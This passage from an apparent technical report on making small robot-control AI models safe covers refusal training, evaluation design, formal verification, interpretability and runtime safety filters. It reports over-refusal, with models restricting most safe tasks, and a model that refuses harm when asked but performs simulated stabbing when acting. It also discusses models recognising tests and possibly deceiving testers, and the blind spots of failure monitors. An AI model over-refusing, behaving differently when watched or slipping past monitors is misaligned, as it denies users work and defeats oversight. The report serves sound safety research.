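These results mostly show growing skill, since the VLAs had hardly refused anything beforehand. To show that narrow training erodes safety training, a team would have to start with a model that refuses harmful orders and test it on the same orders before and after fine-tuning. The drone tests of Cosmos3-Edge are indirect evidence of this erosion, because learning to fly made the model worse at following instructions, and a rule about which orders to refuse is also an instruction.

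### Training that improves safe behaviour

Training a model on examples of refusal can make it much less likely to carry out hazardous tasks. Chen and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of safe demonstrations and refusals, in which the arm starts to move and then returns to its resting position. On a real arm, this cut hazardous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%. But the trained models relied on superficial patterns and could fail when a safe task looked or sounded much like an unsafe one. Jindal and colleagues used only 200 training examples to teach a model to check each object against the robot's limits. It then violated those limits less often than any of the larger companies' models they compared it with.

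The zeros in the "after safety training" rows for EmbodiSafety make the results look better than they are. After Cui and colleagues trained the two small models on 40,000 examples, both models stopped accepting harmful orders, but they also restricted 41 of the 57 safe tasks. Their share of fully correct answers stayed below 30.0%, the most that a program that always takes precautions could score, though such a program would never actually produce a complete answer.

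*E-SocialNav* is a more specific attempt to teach a robot when to stop. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *E-SocialNav*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to choose what a robot should do among pedestrians. After ordinary imitation, they gave it pairs of answers. In one scene the preferred answer was to stop until the path was clear and the rejected one was to continue, while in another it was the reverse. The loss for each pair is:

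loss = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ)))

Here Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and β is 0.1. If the model gives both answers the same probability, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If Δ rises to 10, the loss falls to 0.31. The rejected answers include both needless stops and missed ones, so a model can't lower its loss just by stopping more often.

This training raised the number of test scenes with a correct action from 26 to 33 out of 60. GPT-4o chose correctly in 27. The gain is promising, but with so few scenes the 95% interval runs from about 6 points worse to 29 points better. In one failure, the main model gave the robot a stop command when the correct action was to turn left slowly. For the smallest language model they tried, which had 1.1 billion parameters, Xiao and colleagues reported only how closely its wording matched human answers.

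### When refusing is dangerous

A robot that refuses an order by stopping at the wrong moment can cause an accident. A drone that holds its position keeps draining its battery, and a humanoid that freezes on a staircase may fall. The rule in *ROBOSHACKLES* that any movement is unsafe therefore can't apply to a robot that has to keep moving to stay upright or in the air. When a robot refuses an order, it must still do something physically safe at that moment. A drone, for example, can stay on the ground before take-off or fly to a landing place once it is in the air.

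A robot cannot always reach a person for help, because its network link may be down. After safety training, Cui and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model called for help in 55.6% of the failures that the robot could have fixed itself, up from 7.1%.

False alarms also outnumber correct ones when dangerous orders are rare. On single images, the same safety-trained model restricted 17.4% of safe tasks. If five in 1,000 orders were hazardous, that rate would produce about 173 needless interventions. Even if the model caught all five hazards, about 97% of its interventions would be mistaken, and the people working with the robot would probably learn to override it.

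### What the makers publish

Yang and colleagues evaluated IronLLM in seven categories, from general knowledge to function calling, none of which is safety. They included safety examples in the training data for open-ended questions, but say only that these made up "a controlled proportion" of it. Distillation may have removed some refusals, so a team that uses IronLLM has to run its own refusal tests.

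Google DeepMind publishes more about safety, including the ASIMOV benchmarks. Its model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) says that model cards are meant to cover known limitations and safety performance, so it is the natural place to look for that model's scores. Google DeepMind's robot models are designed to stop when a person enters their working area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

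### A minimum test set

A team can test for all three failures with one set of scenes:

1. Write at least 100 pairs of scenes from the robot's own job that differ only in the danger, such as a door with and without a pet behind it. Include dangers that only the camera shows, orders that are harmful in words, and tasks that need a precaution or a question. Let some dangers appear after the robot has started. On the real robot in Sun, Leet and colleagues' tests, only 12 of 214 refusals came in the middle of a task.

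2. Run every scene both as a question and as a task. Use the robot's own control software, and give the model an explicit way to decline.

3. Test the original model, the fine-tuned one and the final compressed one on the same scenes. Count clear refusals, compliance and nonsense separately, and list the scenes in which only one version refused.

4. Add a program that always gives the same answer, and run the model once without images. Cui and colleagues' safety-trained 4-billion-parameter model got 33.7% of the single-image tasks fully right without seeing the image, compared with 52.2% with it, so much of its score came from the wording alone.

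5. Repeat some scenes on the real robot, with harmless stand-ins for people and animals. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a test with 20 trials per task, in which each additional model took three to eight hours. Published rates are no substitute. In that test GPT-6 Astra refused to harm a human-shaped doll in most trials, while *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* reports that it carried out 17 of 20 attempts to stab one.

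The results for each pair can then be read together:

| Names the danger when asked | Hazardous scene | Harmless twin | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | carries out the order | carries out the order | doesn't recognise the danger |
| yes | carries out the order | carries out the order | recognises the danger but doesn't act on it |
| yes | declines | carries out the order | behaves as intended |
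| yes or no | declines | declines | too cautious |
| yes or no | tries and fails | tries and fails | not skilled enough for the test to show whether it is safe |

The harm rate should cover only hazardous scenes whose harmless twin the robot can complete. If the robot completes all 100 twins and causes no harm in the 100 hazardous scenes, the result supports a claim that it causes harm in under 3% of such scenes.

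## Inspecting and formally verifying a small model

A smaller model may be easier to assure, partly because there is less of it to analyse. Smaller size helps with mathematical proofs mainly when the network is thousands of times smaller than IronLLM. The feasibility of exhaustive testing depends far more on the variety of inputs the robot accepts than on the size of the model.

### What a proof has to cover

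An ordinary test checks one input. Formal verification tries to prove that a network f behaves correctly for every input in a set X:

for every x in X, f(x) has the required property

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a verifier checks a property by searching for a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. For a network that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, X might contain every position and speed at which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and the property might be that the network advises a turn.

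A safety rule that depends on camera images is hard even to state formally. For example, "never move the gripper towards a hand" would need a mathematical description of all the images that show a hand. Researchers therefore mostly study local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every input within a small distance of one example.

X usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier computes bounds on the output. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This sum equals the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, bounds each term separately. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives bounds of 0 and 2 for the sum. The upper bound is too high because the method ignores that the two terms can't both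 be positive.

If its bounds are too wide, a verifier may fail to prove a true property, but it will never prove a false one. The output in this example stays below 1.5, but the verifier can't prove that from the bounds 0 and 2.

The excess also compounds, because each layer starts from the previous layer's bounds. If each of IronLLM's 24 layers doubled the width, the final bounds would be almost 17 million times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, when they used interval arithmetic instead of the usual tighter method for part of the calculation. The change hardly affected the final bounds in a two-layer network, but it moved them by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

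Tighter methods express the bounds as linear functions of the original input, so that related terms can cancel. A verifier can also split the problem into cases. Here, either ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) is zero depending on the sign of x, so treating positive and negative x separately gives the exact bounds of 0 and 1. But n such splits can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verifying robustness in ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method that always reaches an answer takes exponentially long in the worst case.

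### The largest networks so far

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results from the annual competition for verification tools. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The table compares some of the competition's networks, and two language models from a separate study, with IronLLM's 654 million parameters:

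| Network | Parameters | Property in question | IronLLM is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified quadrotor | 275 | the flight stays stable | 2.4 million |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | the advice is right in stated situations | 50,000 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label survives tiny changes to the image | at least 8,600 |
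| GPT-2 small | 124 million | the next token survives tiny changes to the input | 5 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | the label survives changes to some or all pixels | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | one layer keeps attending most to the same token | 2 |

VGGNet16 is close in size to a small language model, but it is an image classifier without attention layers. The competition's transformers share IronLLM's basic design but are much smaller, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The task for each image was to determine whether shifting every pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range could change the label.

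The number of parameters is only one obstacle. To test memory use, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with more than a billion parameters, more than IronLLM has. The network had a single hidden layer, so the bounds could not loosen much. The calculation used 26.8 GB of graphics memory, more than six times what the parameters occupy.

When the design stays the same, size affects how hard a model is to verify. For one set of image classifiers in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, the developers tried two widths. The wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4% compared with 83.5%, but a verifier could prove fewer of its classifications correct under small changes to the image, 60.3% compared with 66.0%. The share of problems that timed out after 1,000 seconds was also higher with the wider version, at 14.3% compared with 6.6%. When the developers allowed larger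 changes to the image, width made almost no difference to the time-outs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified that GPT-2 small's predicted next token would score higher than its 19 closest alternatives in 45 of 50 cases, and higher than every other token in the vocabulary in 20 of 50. Each case took about 18 seconds. At that rate, certifying a 79-token robot plan one token at a time would take about 24 minutes.

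These certificates cover very little. The allowed change to the numbers representing each word was only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates covered no sentence except the original. Results that span several layers also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a complete proof. For GPT-2 medium, Zhang and colleagues could certify only what one layer attends to. They succeeded in 41.1% of cases, each taking about 45 minutes.

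*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a more meaningful behaviour at the scale of GPT-2, but it covered only how a model closes quotation marks for a fixed set of prompts. The researchers had built the verified mechanism into the model, so it was not GPT-2's own, and they found a counterexample outside the chosen prompts.

Even a better verifier could not prove some of the properties we want, because the model does not have them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a planner that goes to a different place when someone says "couch" instead of "sofa" has a fault that verification cannot fix.

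### What the proofs are good for

Verification is more promising for small networks used alongside the language model. The competition includes two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, which their developers suggest could screen inputs for larger systems. A drone could use one to stop unsafe orders before they reach the planner. But another language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only how the classifier processes those numbers.

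Figure's 10-million-parameter balance controller is also within the range of network sizes in the competition. But a proof that the robot stays upright would have to cover the movement of its body as well as the network, over many steps. A team can verify each plan the language model writes instead of verifying the model.

The set of inputs that one of these proofs covers can be far smaller than the range a robot meets in normal work. One of the competition's tasks for indoor robots allows the camera to move by about 10 micrometres or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A hovering drone moves much more than that between two frames.

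The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of a particular chip. This is a concern for robots because LFM2 2.6B answered some questions differently on a drone-sized board than on a desktop computer.

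Progress may be quick, however. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, scored almost as high as the winner and gave no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

### Trying every command

A team can avoid the need for a proof if the robot accepts few enough commands to test them all. With 20 verbs, 50 objects and 10 places, there are:

20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 commands

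At one command per second, the whole test takes under three hours. A 16-bit model of IronLLM's size could just about keep up that pace on a Jetson Orin Nano Super if its answers were 50 tokens long and the software ran close to the hardware's limit. A model ten times as large would need about a day. The test is possible because the list is closed, though using a smaller model saves time.

The result holds only if the model always chooses the most likely token. A model that picks among likely tokens at random could pass the test and fail on the same command later. Each command must also start from the same context. If the previous command stays in the context, there are 100 million pairs to test, which would take more than three years.

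Someone also has to decide the right answer for each command. With a fixed grammar, a program can usually do this. But once the team has 10,000 checked plans, it could look them up in a table instead of using a language model. The model is still useful for matching what people say to a command, though that brings back the problem of free text.

An order of ten tokens from IronLLM's vocabulary of about 152,000 has this many possibilities:

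152,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁵²

A computer that had tested a billion possible orders every second since the universe began would have covered less than one part in 10²⁵ of them. Nearly all of these orders are gibberish, but a robot may still act on them, as the simulated arm in the LIBERO-PRO tests did.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every possible input, and the number of inputs of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. Verifying a claim about all inputs in a set therefore requires the set to have a structure that the verifier can use, such as a formal grammar.

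Even with a closed command list, no VLA, however small, can be tested exhaustively, because it also takes camera images as input. A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains 921,600 brightness values, usually with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits. Most would look like noise, but nobody can list the ones a robot might see. Testing all 10,000 commands with one image therefore does not guarantee how the model will behave on the next frame.

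A text-only planner that relies on another program to describe the image also has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Even if the description only states which of 50 objects are present, there are about 10¹⁵ possible descriptions. Testing a single command with all of them would take 36 million years at one per second. Exhaustive testing is realistic only if the planner receives just the command and perhaps a few simple facts, such as whether the battery is low and whether the gripper is empty.

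### Reading the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. A common method is to train a second, simpler network to imitate part of the model. For any input, only a few of the second network's "features" are active, and each feature gets a label based on the texts that activate it. An inspector reads these labels instead of the model's internal numbers, which are hard to interpret.

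Ladner and Althoff give an example of misleading feature labels. The features for one sentence described growing a pathogen, so an inspector would have refused the request. When a synonym replaced one word, the strongest features described workplace culture, and the inspector would have allowed it. A robot builder who used features to detect dangerous orders could have the same problem.

They tested this in GPT-2 and in four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using one or two types of imitating network for each. After a one-word change, about 18 of GPT-2's 20 strongest features stayed the same with one type of network and about 11 with the other. The four larger models all fell between these figures. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 of the 20 features stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of network.

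Within this range, there is no sign that a smaller model is easier to read. Part of the instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's predictions changed too. Further training cut the guaranteed error of one of GPT-2's imitating networks by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay the same.

Even much smaller networks can be misread. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer with 1,218 parameters and two attention heads, the parts that select which other words to use. Removing either head did no harm in an ordinary test. By a standard measure of sensitivity, one head was about 50,000 times as important as the other, so an engineer relying on it would have pruned the second. But the second head followed the repeated word that the task was about. Across 20 versions of the model, accuracy under deliberate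 disturbances averaged 78.5% after pruning by the sensitivity measure and 84.5% after pruning by Zhang and colleagues' own measure.

They also re-examined two heads in GPT-2 that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words. They could guarantee that one head would keep its target under slight changes to the input in all 60 test sentences, but they could guarantee this for the other head in only one sentence. A description based on single examples can therefore be correct for those examples but unreliable for nearby inputs.

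Compression creates another difficulty, because an explanation of the original model may not fit the compressed one. Elluru and colleagues compared features in the vision parts of two vision-language models before and after compression. They measured how closely the direction that represents each shared feature matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

| Model and compression | Features shared with the original | Average match in direction |
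|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA, half the parameters pruned | 98% | 0.10 |
| BLIP-VQA, 4-bit | 64% | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, half the parameters pruned | 92% | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 4-bit | 76% | 0.73 |

Pruning kept most features but changed how the model represents them. Quantization preserved feature directions better but lost more features and changed which of the less important components the model relied on. A detector for the original model's "knife" feature might therefore fail in either compressed version, so a team using one has to rebuild and retest it on the final model file.

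For VLAs, removing parts and retraining gives a cruder view. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun and colleagues compared ways of cutting half the language layers of OpenVLA-OFT. After retraining, the model scored 91.9% on LIBERO with only those layers' attention parts removed, 65.6% with only the parts that process each token separately removed, and 98.3% with both removed. If each part had a fixed job, removing both should have done the most damage. The result depends on what retraining can repair, so it shows which parts a task doesn't need but not what those parts originally did.

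A model's written reasoning is often the easiest thing to inspect. IronLLM has no thinking mode, so an inspector can read its plan but not its reasons for choosing the east corridor. This limits inspection less than it might seem to, because written reasoning doesn't always match the calculation that produced the answer. Written reasoning can still provide useful clues, such as the missing mentions of a victim in the notes that Chang and colleagues examined. A VLA that outputs only movements provides neither a plan nor reasons to inspect.

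### Recognising a test

All the test results so far would be less reliable if the models could tell that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. There is some evidence that small models are worse at recognising tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal values for test-like prompts and for prompts resembling normal use. They then checked how well this difference separated 400 new prompts of the two kinds. The separation was generally clearer in larger models.

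The trend is plausible but less certain than the title suggests. The researchers scored each model by its best layer, which they chose using the same prompts that produced the score. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck. The main results also leave out Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which didn't follow the trend. The researchers suspected that those models had seen test questions during training. This omission matters for robots because many of the small planners and VLAs use Qwen models.

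*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why, to study how they recognise tests. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as invented website names. In models with 12 billion parameters or more, about 60% of the reasons were of these kinds, and around 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or memories of a known benchmark.

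The reasons the models gave may not be the real ones, but a separate analysis of two of the models supports the pattern. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal that the prompt was a test, compared with about 45% in the larger one.

Rewriting the prompts to remove such cues also changed the models' answers. For the three smallest models, the answer changed in 46.5% to 59.5% of cases among 200 prompts that the models had strongly identified as tests. This is a good reason to write a robot's test orders the way its users talk, but it also means that many test prompts still looked like tests after rewriting.

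Neither study measured whether the models behaved differently when they recognised a test. To deceive its testers strategically, a model would have to recognise the test, have a reason to hide something, and sustain the deception. It is reasonable to expect less strategic deception from a model with under a billion parameters, particularly one that writes no reasoning before it answers. But this is an inference from the models' weak ability to recognise tests, and anyone who wants to argue in a safety case that a model cannot deceive its testers would have to test that directly.

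A small model can behave differently in a test than in use, even without intending to deceive. If it is very sensitive to format, it may respond carefully to a multiple-choice question about a hazard but not to a hurried spoken order involving the same hazard.

Openly visible errors remain a larger problem than hidden ones. Qwen3.5-2B accepted most of the harmful orders in Cui and colleagues' image sequences, and its failures were easy to find because they weren't concealed. But a robot that follows such orders is just as dangerous whether or not it can detect that it is being observed.

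| Kind of inspection | With a smaller model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the whole language model | about the same | current tools can't prove useful properties of IronLLM or of larger models |
| Proof about a separate controller or filter | easier | networks with thousands of parameters are within reach |
| Test of every command in a closed list | easier | each answer takes less time |
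| Test of all free text or camera images | the same | the number of inputs doesn't depend on the model |
| Reading internal features | no clear change | GPT-2's readings were not consistently more stable than those of larger models |
| Reusing explanations after compression | harder | pruning and quantization change the features |
| Checking written reasoning | harder if the model has no thinking mode | there is only the answer to check |
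| Ruling out that the model recognises the test | probably easier | small models rely mostly on format and artificial details |
| Ruling out plain errors | often harder | weaker models tend to make more of them |

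## Limiting the harm when the model is wrong

None of the small models tested so far comes close to an error rate that would let a robot rely on it alone. Engineers therefore surround the model with protection that still works when its output is wrong. The protection usually comes in layers:

| Layer | Takes in | Decides | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | the written plan, the known facts and the rules | accept, reject or ask for a new plan | wrong facts, missing rules, clumsy movements |
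| Motion limit | the next movement command, distances and speeds | pass, change or replace the command | objects the sensors don't show, and harm that has nothing to do with distance |
| Failure detection | the model's internal values or recent outputs | whether to raise an alarm | confident mistakes |
| Fallback | a rejection, an alarm or a missed deadline | which safe action to take | situations in which no action is safe |

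### Checking the plan

During operation, a verifier can send its objections back to the planner. Xu and colleagues tested this on SLoSa's 200 planning problems with an 8-billion-parameter planner, which had up to three attempts at each problem:

| Training of the planner | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within three attempts | Average attempts | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none for this task | 0% | 0.5% | 2.995 | 5,186 |
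| imitation | 62.0% | 68.0% | 1.735 | 2,180 |
| imitation, then practice with the verifier | 74.0% | 77.5% | 1.500 | 1,783 |

With the extra attempts, the best planner found acceptable plans for seven more problems, but 45 still had none. The untrained planner received the same kind of feedback and found an acceptable plan for only one more, so feedback did not make up for its lack of training.

Retries also take time. This planner took a median of 15.9 seconds per plan on a Jetson AGX Orin, so three attempts take about 48 seconds. The example drone from the budget calculations, hovering at 250 W, would use more than 3% of its battery in that time. A robot needs a limit on attempts and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.

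The team also tried the 4-billion-parameter planner on a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks. A vision-language model turned a written safety constraint and photographs of the starting and goal positions into a formal problem. In 30 trials, the verifier accepted 19 plans and rejected 11, which the arm never ran. The arm completed 14 of the accepted plans and failed physically on the other five, because it placed a block too imprecisely or the stack grew beyond its reach.

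Five failures in 19 is a rate of 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 51%. A verifier's approval is therefore weak evidence that a robot will complete the task. A rule about stack height could have led the verifier to reject the plans that failed because the robot couldn't reach, but no rule about the order of steps would have prevented the imprecise placements, because those plans were correct.

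The verifier also depends on correct facts about the scene. If the vision-language model confuses two blocks in the photograph, the verifier will approve a plan based on the wrong layout. The scene can change after approval, too. Rechecking each step's preconditions just before the robot carries it out, preferably with a different sensor, would catch some of these errors. A VLA that outputs only movements has no written plan to verify, so its safety checks have to start with the movements.

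### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple trusted one, and a monitor that switches between them. The two controllers don't have to offer the same functions, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A delivery drone's trusted controller might only brake and hover.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the machine. For simple machines, engineers can calculate the region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller is certain to return the machine to a stable state. For a robot in a building, they usually set limits on speed and distance instead.

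*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a rover steered by a small neural network and supervised by a trusted controller. A LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, scanned the corridor ten times a second. The trusted controller limited the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and to 1 m/s when it came closer. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person confirmed it could continue.

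When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the controller triggered a stop within one 100 ms scan. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor while the zones limited its speed. These were individual runs, so they show that the mechanism can work but don't give a failure rate. The researchers had made the side zones smaller than the front ones because larger side zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

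A less abrupt alternative is a safety filter, which changes each command as little as possible. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands, while Simplex can use the capable controller only inside the region certified for the trusted one. If that region is drawn too tightly, the robot switches to the trusted controller unnecessarily.

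### Control barrier functions

Most recent filters for VLAs and drones use a control barrier function. It is a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Far from danger, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it is only allowed to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it is not allowed to fall at all.

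Take a drone flying straight at a wall at speed v. It can brake at b, and it should stop at least 1 m away. A suitable barrier is the distance left over after braking:

h = distance to the wall − 1 m − v² ÷ (2b)

If the drone accelerates at a, the distance shrinks by v every second and the braking distance grows by v × a ÷ b. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b × (α × h ÷ v − 1)

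With v = 5 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the braking distance is 2.5 m, and the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 m | 10 m | speeding up at 5 m/s² |
| 8.5 m | 5 m | holding speed |
| 6 m | 2.5 m | only braking, at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 3.5 m | 0 | only full braking, at 5 m/s² |

If the model outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² when the drone is 6 m from the wall, the filter sends −2.5 m/s² instead, regardless of how the model arrived at its command.

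The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers put into the formula. Suppose the drone is flying at 5 m/s when the wall comes into view at 3.5 m, and a heavy parcel has reduced its braking from 5 to 3 m/s². Even if the filter orders full braking at once, the drone hits the wall at 2 m/s. Old measurements cause a similar error. At 5 m/s, a distance reading that is 100 ms old is half a metre too long, so the margin has to be half a metre larger.

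This barrier includes the drone's speed, so acceleration affects its rate of change directly. If h depends only on position, acceleration appears only after differentiating twice, and the filter needs a "high-order" barrier like the one in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026). In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) differentiated four times to reach the torques that tilt the drone. A filter that stops differentiating at acceleration can command a manoeuvre that tilts the drone further than its lower-level controller can handle.

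Their filter had no collisions in 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles. That supports a collision rate of under 1% in that simulator, by the usual calculation for runs without a failure. But 39 flights ended in deadlock, with the drone stuck at the edge of an obstacle. A real drone stuck there would eventually run out of battery. Three real flights also ended without a collision. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, the obstacles' positions were known in advance, and the filtered controller was a conventional one. The study therefore doesn't show how well such a filter would protect a drone steered by a VLA using onboard cameras.

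### Tests with vision-language-action models

Two studies put barrier filters around the VLA π0.5 without retraining it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) protects one object per task, such as a glass that the arm shouldn't touch. A vision-language model names the object at the start, a detector finds it, and a tracking program follows it. The filter keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm away from the object. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) maps everything around the robot in three dimensions, and its filter covers the whole arm and whatever the arm is holding.

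| Test | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, simulation, mostly moving objects | collisions | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| | tasks completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| | completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation, still objects | collisions | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| | tasks completed | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| | completed without a collision | 18.3% | 52.1% |
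| Agarwal and Raghunathan, real arm, 16 runs each | touched the object | 11 runs | 3 runs |
| | tasks completed | 13 runs | 11 runs |

The two studies counted collisions differently, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. The drop from 11 runs to 3 on the real arm is unlikely to be chance, since a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the filter did nothing.

When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object the robot was holding out of their filter, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter had a collision rate of 22.4% in the test where the protected object moved farthest. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion lowered the rate only to 18.4%, so better cameras would have prevented few of those collisions. Some of the rest may come from the filter's simplified model of how the arm moves.

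When no command satisfies every constraint, that filter sends the VLA's original command unchanged. This is hard to defend, because it removes the protection when the robot has the least room. Stopping the arm would usually be safer. The vision-language model also identified the wrong object in six of 624 runs, so the filter guarded the wrong one.

A robot that has to pick up a banana can't treat it as an obstacle, so Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to remove the target from the map. If the detector misidentified a hand as the banana, the filter would let the gripper close on the hand. Distance filters also don't account for what objects do, so they would let an arm put a power bank on a hot cooktop as long as the arm hit nothing on the way.

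### Detecting that the model is failing

A failure detector is a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the model is failing. Many detectors compute a score at each step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer can record scores from successful runs and choose a value that only, say, 10% of them exceed. Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to this method, and *SAFE* (2025) uses it to limit false alarms in VLAs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee assumes new runs resemble the recorded ones. It therefore no longer applies when conditions change, which is when the robot most needs the detector.

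A detector that never raises an alarm would also meet a limit on false alarms. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore required their detector to catch a minimum share of failures in time as well. The detector is a 6.6-million-parameter network that takes the VLA's internal values as input. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure.

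The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score 20%.

| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-X, with a whole skill left out of training | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The detector did barely better than chance on a real robot with a new task. The other methods did worse there, so the weakness is common to the field.

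The calibration procedure gives no threshold if the data can't support both the false-alarm limit and the detection limit. For false-alarm limits of 15% to 50%, it gave none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs. Where it did give a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of runs and the detection limit in 57–90%, depending on the target.

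Most of a failure detector's alarms can be false, as with rare dangerous orders. If a robot fails 10 tasks in 100, and its detector catches 60% of failures in time with a 20% false-alarm rate, the detector will catch six failures, miss four and interrupt 18 tasks that would have succeeded. Three quarters of its alarms are false, and that share rises as the robot fails less often.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) detects failures without needing recordings of earlier ones. It measures how far the model's internal values lie from those in its training data, and how much its newest action chunk disagrees with the previous one. Frequent disagreement probably means the robot is failing. The method can miss a model that confidently stops or ignores the instruction, because its movements are consistent and look familiar. The arm that reached for the salad dressing regardless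 of the order failed in this way, and compression may make such failures more common.

### Whether small models know when they are unsure

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 200 answers given with 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the model is overconfident, and a rule such as "ask for help below 80%" will let too many errors through.

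There is no direct evidence on how calibration changes with size in robot models. The closest comparison comes from Seligmann and colleagues, who tested their failure detector on X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion by their count). On LIBERO-Plus, the detector scored 0.94 out of 1 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one, on a measure that combines false alarms and missed failures. It also did better for the smaller model on all six real tasks. These results are encouraging, but the score tends to rise when a model fails more often, and the two models differ in design. A good outside detector also doesn't make the model's own confidence reliable.

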